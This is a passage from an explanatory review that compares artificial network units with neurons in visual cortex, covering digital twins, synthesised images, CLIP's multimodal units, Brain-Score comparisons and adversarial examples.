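R is the number of matches, N is the number of units, and the exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. If α is 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has about four times as many matches, so the share of units that match falls by 60 per cent. Untrained networks had few matches and no consistent trend, so having more units to choose from does not explain the growth.

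The matching units also became more selective as the models grew. For vision models, the team showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most strongly activated each unit and asked whether they shared one visual feature. In larger models, GPT-5.4 found a shared feature more often for matching units and less often for the others. A language model is not an ideal judge, but two statistical measures of selectivity gave similar results. One matching unit picked out JavaScript from a mixture of programming languages almost perfectly.

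Dravid and colleagues explain both trends with a model of superposition. They rank features by importance and assume that the importance of feature r is proportional to r^−β, with β greater than 1. The network has a limited budget, proportional to N, for separating features from one another. The best way to use it gives each feature a separation of

s = (r₀ / r)^β − 1

up to a cutoff r₀, and leaves all less important features mixed. The cutoff grows as N^(1/β). If β is 2, a network with four times as many units isolates twice as many features, and those it had already isolated become cleaner. Isolated features produce similar units in different networks, while each network mixes the rest in its own way. The observed exponents correspond to values of β between about 1.4 and 2.

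In a small language model, the matching units made up 2,672 of 36,864 units, and removing them damaged the model's predictions much more than removing the same number of other units from the same layers. However, the method finds only features that a single unit represents in both models, so it misses shared features that the networks represent with combinations of units. Dravid and colleagues also list DINOv3, Meta's large vision transformer, as a failure case.

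### Orientation tuning in vision transformers

Transformers have no built-in local filters, so it is less obvious that they would develop orientation tuning like V1's. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *IRIS* using striped patches at 36 angles, five stripe widths and four phases. To make the response independent of stripe position, they squared the responses to the four phases, averaged them and took the square root, much as the energy model of complex cells does.

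Before measuring tuning in a transformer, researchers have to decide what counts as a unit. Mohan and colleagues used three definitions:

- **Raw coordinates** are the individual numbers that a transformer passes from layer to layer. A designer could rotate these lists and adjust the surrounding weights without changing what the network does, so a single coordinate has no special meaning.
- **Units after a nonlinear function** do have a special status, because the function acts on each one separately.
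- **Sparse autoencoder features** are directions that may combine many coordinates. The team considered them the closest to units with one meaning.

Autoencoder features tuned to orientation appeared in every type of transformer tested, mostly in early layers. They responded at more than half their maximum within about 15 to 40 degrees of the preferred angle, a range similar to V1's. The depth to which this selectivity lasted depended mainly on the training method. It faded earliest in AIMv2, which learns by predicting images piece by piece, while a network trained to fill in missing parts of images retained the most selective features in its deep layers.

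The team also followed one network, a version of CLIP, during training, and only for this did they use the units after the nonlinear function. Some of these units were selective before training. Training increased the number of selective units in the early and middle layers and reduced it in the deep ones. Orientation selectivity in young animals also appears before visual experience, but the random weights of an untrained network are a very different starting point from a retina and cortex shaped by evolution.

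A linear readout could recover the angle of the stripes at every layer, explaining more than 95 per cent of its variance, even where orientation no longer had much influence on which images produced similar activity. Counting selective units can therefore greatly underestimate what a population represents. The tests averaged each response over the whole image and used only artificial stripes, so they do not show whether the units have small receptive fields like those in V1.

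### Units that respond to a person's image and name

The closest artificial counterparts of human concept cells come from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. OpenAI describes a unit that responds to a picture of a spider, the printed word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man, in costume or drawn. This range of responses resembles that of the human Halle Berry cell.

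*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes units of this kind for other people and subjects. A Donald Trump unit also responds, more weakly, to Mike Pence. The network has no exact Jennifer Aniston unit, but a unit for the television series *Friends* responds to her. Human concept cells show similar overlaps, and in both cases the unit or cell seems to represent a cluster of associated things instead of one individual.

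CLIP's units differ from the human cells in several ways. They belong to its image network, which is separate from the network that processes captions, so they can respond to a name only when it is printed in a picture. Some human cells also respond to the spoken name. CLIP learned its associations from a huge collection of captioned images and stopped learning when training ended, whereas a patient's cells reflect personal memories and can change with new ones. Printed text can also override everything else in a picture for CLIP, while a person who reads a misleading label on a dog still recognises the dog. For example, one unit responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, and adding dollar signs to a photograph of a dog can make CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank.

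CLIP also doesn't have a unit for everything it can recognise. It can often recognise photographs of San Francisco, but OpenAI found no unit for the city and no simple combination of units for "California" and "city". The information is probably spread across many units, as in a population code.

*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) also found such units in a language model that had learned only from text, rather than from pairs of images and captions, and received images through a separate vision network. Changing the activity of these units removed the corresponding concepts from the model's descriptions of images, which is direct evidence that the model uses them. Recordings of human concept cells cannot provide such evidence because they only measure activity.

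## Using network models to find what a neuron responds to

Feature visualisation works on an artificial unit because backpropagation can calculate how each pixel affects the unit's output. Nobody can do this for a living neuron, but researchers can train a network, called a digital twin, to reproduce the neuron's responses. They then synthesise an image that strongly activates the model neuron and show that image to the animal.

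Three groups introduced versions of this closed loop in 2019. Edgar Walker and colleagues worked on mouse V1, and Pouya Bashivan and colleagues on macaque V4. Carlos Ponce and colleagues recorded from macaque IT and used a neuron's firing to steer an image generator directly, without a model of the neuron.

### The closed loop, step by step

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, ran the loop over two days. On the first day, they showed an awake mouse 5,100 photographs for half a second each while a microscope measured calcium in several thousand V1 neurons. They showed 100 of the photographs ten times each to measure how much each neuron's response to the same image varied.

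Overnight, they trained several networks to predict every neuron's response to every photograph, and averaged the predictions. Each network has a core of three convolutional layers, which all the neurons share, and a small readout for each neuron. A readout of this kind computes

r_i = f(b_i + Σ_k w_ik h_k(p_i))

where h_k(p_i) is the activity of the core's feature map k at position p_i, and f keeps the predicted response r_i from falling below zero. Training finds the position p_i, the weights w_ik and the constant b_i for each neuron. A neuron therefore adds only a few values of its own, while the filters in the core learn from the responses of thousands of neurons. Without this sharing, 5,100 photographs would be far too few to train a deep network for one cell. Two further parts of the model correct for the mouse's eye movements and for the effects of running and pupil size.

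The team tested the model on photographs left out of its training data. The median normalised correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.71, across 33,714 neurons in 14 mice. Normalising divides the correlation by the highest value that the neuron's variability allows. For example, if variability limits the correlation to 0.80, a raw correlation of 0.57 gives a normalised value of 0.71.

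The team then synthesised a most exciting input for each neuron, the image for which the model predicts the largest response. The method is feature visualisation, using the neuron's predicted response instead of an artificial unit's output. Researchers also limit the image's contrast, because raising it would otherwise be the easiest way to increase the response. On the second day, the team found the same neurons under the microscope and showed the mouse the synthesised images.

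Searching through photographs would be a poor substitute in this case. When Ding and colleagues ran 41 million pieces of photographs through the model, only 0.006 per cent produced at least 85 per cent of the response to the most exciting input. At that rate, a session with 5,000 photographs would usually include none that produced such a strong response.

### Mouse neurons with two-part receptive fields

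A single most exciting input shows what a neuron is selective for but not which variations it tolerates. Ding and colleagues therefore synthesised 20 more images for each neuron, making them as different from one another as possible while requiring each to produce at least 85 per cent of the maximum predicted response.

A simulated simple cell's response to a grating falls roughly with the cosine of the shift in the stripes' phase. Keeping the response to at least 85 per cent of its maximum allows a shift of at most 32 degrees, so all 20 images look much the same. A simulated complex cell, based on the energy model, responds equally at every phase, so its images show stripes in many positions. The team scored how varied each set of images was, from 0 for an ideal simple cell to 1 for an ideal complex cell, and found mouse neurons spread along the whole scale.

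Many of the neurons in between had a receptive field with two parts. In one part, the pattern was nearly the same in all 20 images. The other part contained pieces from different positions in a single texture. These neurons tolerate shifts in one part of the field but not in the other, which Ding and colleagues call bipartite invariance.

To test this description, they showed the mice new images built from it. Images with a fixed pattern in one part and random pieces of texture in the other produced 86 per cent as much activity as the original 20. Images with random pieces of texture across the whole field produced only 31 per cent, so these neurons are not just complex cells tuned to unusual patterns. Both parts contribute to the response, but the variable part contributes more. Blanking the fixed part of the most exciting input reduced the response to 74 per cent, and blanking the variable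 part reduced it to 33 per cent.

In about 77 per cent of neurons, the variable part preferred finer detail than the fixed part. High-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 have a similar preference, which suggests that these neurons also help detect the border between an object and a background with a different texture. The team ran over a million patches of bird photographs, with the birds' outlines marked, through the model. For 51 per cent of neurons, the division between the two parts matched the outline better in the patches that drove the strongest responses than in random ones, and for 5 per cent it matched worse. When the researchers replaced bird and background with gratings, 99 per cent of the model neurons responded most to an image that contained a border. Most simulated simple and complex cells preferred a single grating.

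The evidence about borders is weaker than the evidence for the two parts, because it comes only from the model. The gratings also showed that the variable part goes with the finer texture, whether that texture belongs to the bird or the background. A cell with this preference could help find a border but not determine which side is the object.

The same measure of variety allowed a rare test of Hubel and Wiesel's idea that cells build tolerance by combining the outputs of less tolerant cells. The test used 706 connected pairs of V1 neurons from MICrONS, a project that recorded from one mouse's visual cortex and then mapped its connections with an electron microscope. On average, the receiving cell scored 0.16 higher than the sending cell. The difference was 0.14 in pairs whose fibres ran close together without connecting.

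This gap is small and based on only 19 sending neurons. On average, the receiving cells were no more tolerant than cells that received no connection. The gap seems to arise because less tolerant neurons make more connections. Both results fit a hierarchy within a single layer of V1, but they do not show how a cell acquires its tolerance.

### Neurons that one feature drives and another suppresses

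In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Katrin Franke and colleagues examined the images that make a neuron fire least. In the classical account, a feature detector fires when its pattern appears and is nearly silent otherwise, so the images that leave it silent should have nothing in common.

The team used recordings from 453 V1 neurons and 394 V4 neurons in macaques that had looked at thousands of photographs. The cores of the digital twins came from networks already trained to classify images. The researchers kept only neurons whose predicted responses to new photographs correlated above 0.4 with their average recorded responses. That left 443 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4, so the V4 results describe only the more predictable half of the sample.

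The researchers then ran 1.2 million photographs through each twin. Some neurons responded strongly to a few photographs and hardly at all to the rest, as a classical detector should. Others responded to most photographs in a graded way, and these tended to fire steadily even when the screen was grey. The two kinds were not sharply divided, but by the team's cut-off about four-fifths of the V4 neurons were graded.

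A steady resting rate lets a neuron signal by firing either faster or slower. In the formula for an artificial unit, y = f(w·x + b), b represents the resting rate. This example uses invented numbers for two neurons with the same weights.

| Image | w·x | Firing rate if b = 20 | Firing rate if b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred feature | +40 | 60 | 40 |
| Unrelated image | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Suppressing feature | −15 | 5 | 0 |

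The second neuron responds the same way to the unrelated image and the suppressing one, but in the first neuron a low firing rate also gives information about the image.

For most graded neurons, the ten least effective photographs resembled one another more than they resembled random photographs, and about as much as the ten most effective ones resembled one another. A V4 neuron might respond most to one arrangement of curves or colours and least to another. In V1, the suppressing images differed from the preferred ones in orientation, stripe width or texture. Standard models do not predict these results. In simulations, the least effective images for a simple cell were its preferred stripes shifted in phase, and those for a complex cell had nothing in common.

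To measure how much the two features explain, the team scored about 200,000 images by their similarity to a neuron's most and least effective images. Together, the two scores accounted for 23 per cent of the variation in the predicted responses of graded V4 neurons, compared with 4 per cent for scores based on two random images. Replacing only the least effective image with a random one also made the prediction worse for graded neurons, but had little effect for the others.

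Two features therefore describe only part of what such a neuron does. The highly selective neurons still fit the classical account of a feature detector, but a graded neuron's firing rate indicates where an image lies between two patterns, and the pattern that silences it can be as specific as the one that excites it. The features recur across the population, since an image that strongly excited one neuron often suppressed others, even in a different monkey. The team also found graded neurons with both kinds of feature in three visual areas of the mouse.

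### Reading off the computation of a dot detector

A digital twin can predict what a neuron prefers without explaining how the preference arises, because its calculations are spread over millions of weights. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* (2026), Cowley, Stan and colleagues reduced a 60-million-parameter model of macaque V4 to separate models of single neurons, each about 5,000 times smaller. Their 2023 preprint, *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, describes the method in detail.

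The team first trained the large model on 44 recording sessions with about 78,000 different images. It explained about 60 per cent of the variance in V4 responses after correction for noise, compared with about 45 per cent for the best network trained only to recognise objects. A small network trained directly on the recordings explained only 11 per cent of the variance, because there were too few images. The team therefore had the large model predict responses to 12 million photographs and trained the small network to reproduce those predictions, a method called distillation. They then removed the filters that contributed least, retrained the network, and stopped when accuracy had dropped by 5 per cent. The typical final network had 164 filters, few enough to print in one diagram, and explained 55 per cent of the variance.

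One of the compact models responded most to three or four small dots. It had no centre-surround filter that detected dots, though that would be the obvious way to detect them. Cowley and colleagues set filters to zero to find out which ones mattered. Removing one filter in the fourth layer made the model insensitive to dot size. No single filter in the third layer was as important, and the team could remove about 40 of the 54 there with little effect on size selectivity.

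Six of the remaining filters explained most of the preference. Four each respond to a different quarter of a dot's outline and shift their output so that, for a small dot, all four outputs land on the same point. The other two respond to long edges and inhibit the result. The next table shows the model's steps with invented numbers.

| Dot | Output of each outline filter | Outputs that overlap | Inhibition | Total | After the threshold |
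|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 0.2 | 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Small | 1 | 4 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Large | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

A tiny dot excites the outline filters too weakly. A large dot excites them well, but their outputs land in different places and the dot's long edges cause strong inhibition.

The compact models for different neurons had similar filters in their early layers and differed mainly in how later layers combined them. When the team made the models for all the neurons share the filters in the first three layers, ten filters per layer were enough to predict V4 responses better than the object-recognition network did, and more than about 50 brought little improvement. If the brain works in the same way, V4 neurons with very different preferences could draw on the same cells in V1 and V2, without a separate pathway for each preference. According to the 2026 paper, models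 of V1 and IT neurons could also be greatly compressed.

### Textures and objects along the visual pathway

*Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (Wang and Ponce, 2026) uses the other kind of loop, which has no digital twin but relies on a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into an image. The experimenters show a monkey a block of 25 to 40 generated images, each for a tenth of a second, and score every image by the firing it produces at one recording site. A search algorithm then draws new lists of numbers close to those that scored best, and the generator turns them into the next block. Over several dozen blocks, the images change in ways that make the neuron fire more.

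The result depends on what images the generator can produce, so the researchers ran two searches at once for each site. One used DeePSim, which produces textures and fragments but no complete objects. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* used a generator of this type and describes it as able to combine an enormous number of contours, spots, colours and textures. The other search used BigGAN, which produces realistic pictures of single objects. A search counted as successful if firing rose clearly above its level in the first two blocks.

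| Area | Successful searches with textures | Successful searches with objects |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

In V1 and V4, the final textures also produced more firing than the final objects. In posterior IT, the two produced about equal firing, and many neurons responded well to either rather than simply switching from textures to objects.

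The two final images for one IT site usually looked very different overall. In one case, the texture search ended with a brown curved surface and the object search with a bird on grass, whose neck had a similar curve. Wang and Ponce conclude that the neurons respond to local features that occur in many objects, which they consider more likely than superposition. The statistical support is modest. Pairs from the same site had an average similarity of 0.41, as measured using an image-recognition network, compared with 0.40 for pairs from different sites. Maps of the image regions that mattered agreed better within a site than between sites, but the typical correlation was only 0.13.

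Shared features make it risky to name neurons after categories. In the Harvard Gazette's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’* (2026), Wang warns that calling a cell a "cat neuron" can be misleading, since people choose the test pictures and may overlook the pattern the cell responds to.

In IT, optimised textures produced more firing than optimised objects between 50 and 90 milliseconds after an image appeared, but less from about 110 milliseconds. V4 showed no such reversal. The reversal in IT came at roughly the same time as the switch that Shi and colleagues found in face patches. In the artificial networks that Wang and Ponce tested, units in every layer, including the final classification layer, reached higher activity with textures than with objects.

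Wang and Ponce acknowledge that the comparison is weaker because the generators differ in more than textures and objects. DeePSim takes 4,096 numbers as input and BigGAN takes 256, and DeePSim can reproduce an arbitrary photograph much more faithfully. A V1 neuron with a small receptive field may respond only to an edge in one exact place, and BigGAN may be unable to put an edge there without changing the whole object. This could explain why BigGAN failed completely in V1, but not why it did as well as DeePSim in IT with the same search algorithm.

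The experiments also help with an older disagreement about tuning curves. Face cells often have ramp-shaped tuning, while other neurons seem to have a peak. After some searches with BigGAN, the researchers varied the final image step by step along 10 to 20 independent directions. When the search had raised firing strongly, 52 per cent of the tuned directions gave a peak and 12 per cent a ramp, compared with 25 per cent and 36 per cent when it had not. A ramp can therefore be one side of a peak that lies outside the range of images tested, although this does not prove that the ramps of face cells arise this way.

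### Stating a neuron's preference in words

People may interpret an image that excites a neuron in different ways, so Lad and colleagues tried to automate the interpretation, using the macaque twins from the dual-feature study. For each neuron, they selected the 15 photographs that the twin predicted would be most effective. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a Google model that processes text and images, described each photograph in detail and then summarised what the descriptions had in common. For neurons of the graded kind, it also summarised the 15 least effective photographs. One V4 neuron's summary described a prominent, high-contrast feature resembling an eye. The V1 summaries mentioned oriented edges, stripe width and contrast, although Gemini was not given the known preferences of V1 neurons.

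If a summary is right, new images made from it should affect the neuron in the same way as the original photographs. The team used an image generator, which had no access to those photographs, to make several pictures from each summary. Because the summaries were often vague about position, size and angle, a program then shifted, scaled and rotated each picture to find its best version. As a control, random photographs were adjusted in the same way. The table gives the share of neurons for which the twin's response to the best picture was in the top 5 per cent of its responses to natural images, or in the bottom 5 per cent for suppressing features.

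| Area and type of summary | Pictures made from the summary | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| V4, exciting | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V1, exciting | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V4, suppressing | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, suppressing | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The controls show that the adjustments alone could not produce these results. Under a stricter threshold of the top 1 per cent, exciting summaries still succeeded for 84 per cent of V4 neurons and 81 per cent of V1 neurons.

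The test is lenient in other ways. One good picture is enough to pass, and a picture in the top 5 per cent can still be much less effective than the 15 photographs behind the summary. A summary can also pass while omitting much of the variation a neuron tolerates. For the eye-like neuron, the generated pictures did not fully reproduce its tolerance of different background colours. Most importantly, no monkey saw any of the pictures. The same twin was used to select the photographs and to score the results, and several of the models involved were trained on similar collections of images. The summaries therefore describe the twins well but remain hypotheses about the neurons.

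### Does the image reflect the neuron or the model?

The same problem affects every synthesised image. A network can predict responses to photographs accurately and still be wrong about images unlike any photograph, and optimisation tends to find such images because it makes whatever changes raise the prediction. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) used a model of human brain scans to synthesise an image for a region that responds to faces. The model predicted about four times as much activity in that region for the synthesised image as for a photograph of a face. The image had face-like features, but nobody tested it on a person, so the extra activity may exist only in the model.

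Restricting the search to realistic images reduces this risk, but the generator's training can then bias the result. Bladon and Bent point out that a generator that has learned to draw faces may produce a face because of its training, not because the brain region prefers faces. In Wang and Ponce's experiments, the increase in firing was real because the images were scored by the neurons' responses, but BigGAN would have drawn an object whatever the neuron preferred. Running two generators side by side helps because a feature that appears in both results is less likely to come from either generator.

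The best check on methods that use a twin is to test their images in living animals. Ding and colleagues showed eight mice sets of 20 varied images, with a separate set for each of 500 neurons. The images produced 75 per cent as much activity as the most exciting input, while the model had predicted at least 85 per cent. The team also made control images by changing the most exciting input in random directions. These were closer to it, pixel by pixel, than any of the 20, but produced only 55 per cent as much activity as the varied images. The neurons therefore tolerate the particular changes the model found, not just any small change. Networks with a different architecture led to similar images, and recordings with electrodes gave similar measures of variety, so the result does not depend on one network design or on calcium imaging.

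Cowley and colleagues tested 78 V4 neurons in monkeys with images synthesised from their compact models. These images produced about 2.5 times as much firing as random photographs, while the best of 500,000 photographs, chosen by the same models, produced about 2.4 times as much. The models had predicted a clear advantage for the synthesised images, so they overestimated the response to images unlike those they were trained on.

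A subtler experiment from the same study is more convincing. The team altered photographs so slightly that they looked almost the same, choosing changes that the models predicted would raise or lower a neuron's response. Firing rose by 84 per cent on average with the changes meant to raise it and fell by 33 per cent with those meant to lower it. A photograph can be altered this slightly in countless ways, so a model that had learned only which kinds of photograph a neuron responds to would be unlikely to find both a change that raises the response and one that lowers it.

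The evidence for suppressing features is less direct. In the dual-feature study, the photograph that the twin ranked lowest among 75 test images produced weak firing in graded neurons, usually below the resting rate. But the team checked its synthesised suppressing images only with a second, independently trained model, and two models trained on the same recordings can share the same mistakes. *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4* reports successful tests of exciting images for V4 neurons in living monkeys, which gives some support to the similar twins that Lad and colleagues used.

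Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, proposes the stricter standard that a model must produce images that drive a neuron's firing to chosen levels across its whole range, not only to its maximum.

Even a model that passed this test might reach its predictions by different steps from the brain's. The dot detector's six filters are a hypothesis about wiring, because two networks with different wiring can give the same responses to every image an experimenter has time to show. Cowley and colleagues suggest tracing the connections into V4 and disturbing parts of the circuit. Their model predicts that a dot-selective neuron receives excitation from cells that detect small curves and inhibition from cells that detect long edges. It also predicts that the same V1 and V2 cells send input to V4 neurons that have quite different preferences.

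## How closely artificial networks match visual cortex

A digital twin predicts a neuron's responses partly because researchers train it on recordings of that neuron. Other networks are trained only on photographs, without neural data, so any resemblance between their units and real neurons has to come from the images, the task or the network's design. Since the early 2010s, researchers have compared hundreds of these networks with the visual cortex of monkeys and humans. The best account for about half of the explainable variance in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, and that share has hardly changed in ten years.

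### How researchers score a network

The usual method is regression. Researchers show the same images to an animal and to a network, then find the weighted sum of one layer's units that best matches each neuron:

ŷ(x) = w·z(x) + b

Here z(x) is the layer's activity for image x, and ŷ(x) is the predicted response. A layer often has more units than the experiment has images. Many sets of weights would then fit the recorded responses exactly, noise included. Ridge regression discourages this by minimising

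Σ_x [y(x) − ŷ(x)]² + α Σ_k w_k²

where y(x) is the measured response and α sets the penalty for large weights. The researchers then test the weights on images that they left out of the fit.

No model can predict a neuron's random variability, so researchers correct for it. Suppose a neuron's responses have a variance of 10, and researchers find by repeating the same images that 4 of this is noise. A model that accounts for 3 of the remaining 6 has a predictivity of 50 per cent. Many studies instead report a normalised correlation, which in simple cases is the square root of predictivity, so a value of 0.71 means that the model accounts for about half of the explainable variance.

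Brain-Score, an online leaderboard launched in 2018, applies such tests to any network that researchers submit. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) describes its tests for V4 and IT, which use 2,560 images and recordings from 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT. The regression learns from 90 per cent of the images and predicts the responses to the rest. The procedure runs ten times, each with a different split of the images. Brain-Score also has behavioural tests, which measure how closely a network's mistakes in telling objects apart match those of primates.

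Representational similarity analysis, the main alternative, needs no fitted weights. Researchers measure how much the responses to each pair of images differ, first across the neurons and then across the network's units. A set of 100 images gives two lists of 4,950 differences, and the correlation between the lists is the score. If two faces produce similar activity in IT while a face and a chair do not, a good model should show the same pattern.

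A high regression score is limited evidence that a network resembles visual cortex, because a weighted sum of thousands of units can imitate a neuron that no single unit resembles. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* points out that two networks could make identical predictions for every possible image and still encode the information differently. When the researchers limited the regression to a few units, trained networks were generally easier to distinguish from networks with random weights. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* reports that network units selective for faces, bodies or places were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting activity in the human brain areas that respond most to those categories.

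### Better classifiers were better models, up to a point

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues compared many convolutional networks and found that those that recognised objects better also better predicted the responses of IT neurons. The best network accounted for nearly half of the explainable variance in these responses, though it had not been trained on neural data. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) note in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that it also predicted IT responses better than a network trained directly on the recordings. These results suggested that the need to recognise objects had shaped this part of the cortex, and that neuroscientists would get better models of the brain as engineers built better classifiers. Networks trained without labels later also predicted IT responses well, which weakened the case that object recognition in particular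 had shaped IT.

Linsley and colleagues found that Brain-Score results for IT rose with ImageNet accuracy until networks classified about 70 per cent of photographs correctly, then fell among more accurate networks. They saw the same reversal in a second set of recordings, from monkeys that looked at different parts of natural images. Of the hundreds of networks they tested on these recordings, 111 matched human accuracy and four exceeded it. One of the four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted IT activity no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

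To find out why, the team asked people to mark the parts of photographs that help identify an object, then calculated which pixels most influenced each network's answer. An adversarially trained network, which had learned to resist small misleading changes to its input, matched people best, capturing about half of the variance in their maps. More accurate networks matched people less well, and some relied on backgrounds, textures or printed labels. Training networks to classify images using the parts people had marked also made them better at predicting IT. This supports the idea that the most accurate classifiers use different cues from primates.

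Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks themselves so that they could vary size and training data separately. They fitted these curves to the scores:

Neural: S = 0.48 − 0.55 C^−0.16

Behavioural: S = 1 − 1.4 C^−0.06

Here C is the amount of training computation, in units of 10¹³ operations. The formulas give the following values.

| Training operations | Neural score | Behavioural score |
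|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10²¹ | 0.45 | 0.54 |

The neural score levels off at 0.48, while the behavioural score keeps rising slowly towards a perfect 1. By this formula, a behavioural score of 0.9 would take about 10³² operations, far more than any training run has used. The neural limit cannot be compared directly with half of the variance in IT, because Gokce and Schrimpf calculated it from normalised correlations in several areas.

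A low score can also result from fitting the regression to too little neural data. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, tested networks on eight datasets, from electrode recordings in monkeys to human brain scans. On all eight, more pretraining eventually stopped improving the scores. But the scores kept rising when they fitted the regression to more neural data, by about the same amount each time the data doubled. The amount of neural data affected the scores more than anything else they varied. Correcting for noise does not make up for a shortage of data, so with more recordings the networks might predict some of the half of the variance that they now miss.

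The team also trained the networks themselves on neural data, using six of the eight datasets, one at a time. With five of them, scores rose steadily as the team added data, and the gains carried over to other datasets. Training on the sixth, a noisy set of scalp recordings, made the scores slightly worse.

There is stronger evidence that scores level off than that they decline. Linsley and colleagues drew their trend through the best-scoring networks at each level of accuracy, so relatively few networks determine its shape. In the 2026 comparison, large recent networks such as DINOv3 had similar scores, with no general decline.

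### The case for convergence

Networks may continue to grow more similar to each other after they stop growing more similar to the brain. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, named after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. It holds that networks trained on large and varied data tend towards the same representation of the world. The reasoning, as Mineault (2026) summarises it in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, is that if a network samples reality densely enough, only one geometry fits what it has seen. A brain that evolved and learned in the same world should then arrive at a similar geometry.

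Several findings support the idea that different networks converge on similar representations. Very different learning rules produce edge filters like those in V1, and curve detectors recur across separately trained networks. Gokce and colleagues found that a network's design strongly affected how well it matched neural data when training data were scarce, but mattered much less after extensive training. Researchers have also matched the representations of language models to those of vision models without using any paired text and images.

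The most direct evidence comes from *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, which compared 162 vision models. Some dimensions of the models' activity recurred across different designs, training goals and image collections, and these dimensions captured high-level properties of objects. Models with more of these universal dimensions were better at predicting activity in macaque IT, with a correlation of 0.74. This suggests that the shared dimensions are not accidents of engineering.

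However, this correlation concerns the ranking of the models and does not measure how much of the activity in IT the best of them predict. It could be strong even if every model failed to predict the same half of that activity.

### Predicting the network from the neurons

Regression can also predict a network's units from neurons. Mineault reports that Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar did this in 2026 and found that neurons predict units less well than units predict neurons. Neural activity did not predict some units, which suggests that networks represent features that the recorded neurons do not. Units in adversarially trained networks were easier to predict.

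This result seems to conflict with a 2025 study in which Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner found that networks and brains share a small number of universal dimensions. Mineault suggests that both results hold because the method that found the shared dimensions gives the most weight to dimensions along which activity varies most.

For example, suppose a network's activity varies along ten independent dimensions. It shares two with the brain, each with a variance of 10. The other eight, each with a variance of 0.25, are found only in the network.

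| | Number of dimensions | Total variance | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared with the brain | 2 | 20 | 91% |
| Found only in the network | 8 | 2 | 9% |

The network and the brain appear nearly identical when the comparison is weighted by variance. The network can also predict the response of any neuron that depends on the two shared dimensions. But the neurons contain no information about the network's other eight dimensions, so they cannot predict the response of a unit that encodes one of them. Real networks also fail to predict about half of the variance in IT, so the mismatch goes in both directions.

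Dimensions of neural activity with little variance can affect how stable the neural code is. In 2019 Carsen Stringer and colleagues ranked the dimensions of activity in mouse V1 by variance and found that the variance of the Nth dimension fell roughly as 1/N. They argued that with a slower decline, tiny changes in an image could cause large changes in the response, and that with a faster one, the neurons could represent less detail.

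### Images that fool networks but not people

Artificial networks do have this kind of instability. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a change too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify a photograph. Such images are called adversarial examples. The next year, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues explained how many tiny changes can add up. If each input value moves by ε in the direction that raises a unit's weighted sum, the sum grows by

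ε Σ_i |w_i|

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If every weight in a weighted sum of these values has a size of 0.01, changing each value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the sum increases it by 15. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift the sum by only 0.04.

Adversarial training reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. At each step, researchers look for the small change to an image that most misleads the network, then train the network to give the correct answer anyway. This usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary photographs. Single neurons in the brain are also vulnerable. Cowley and colleagues changed the firing of V4 neurons with barely visible alterations, and in 2022 Chong Guo and colleagues found that IT neurons were about as sensitive to targeted changes as units in adversarially trained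 networks. People still recognise the objects, so the stability of human vision may depend on how the brain combines signals from many neurons.

Networks can also differ from people in the cues they use. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When people chose one of the two categories, they chose the shape about 96 per cent of the time. A standard ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, did so only 22 per cent of the time. Some newer networks have much less of this texture bias. In 2023 Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported that a vision transformer with 22 billion weights chose the shape 87 per cent of the time. But a network that favours shape in this test can still use other cues that people ignore, such as the backgrounds and labels that Linsley and colleagues found.

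Model metamers, the reverse of adversarial examples, are images that a network responds to in the same way although they look different to people. To make one, researchers start with noise and adjust it until a chosen layer responds almost exactly as it does to a photograph. In 2023 Jenelle Feather and colleagues found that metamers made from the late layers of standard networks were often unrecognisable to people, and often to other networks too. Each network is therefore insensitive to some differences that people notice, and these vary from network to network. Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise but did not remove the mismatch with human perception. According to Linsley and colleagues, metamers and visual illusions were still hard to model without special measures as of 2025.

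### Predicting a neuron and controlling it

Synthesised images can also reveal differences between networks that predict neurons equally well. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained version. They recorded from face patches in the IT cortex of two macaques and fitted each network to the neurons' responses to 800 photographs. Both networks predicted responses to new photographs about equally well.

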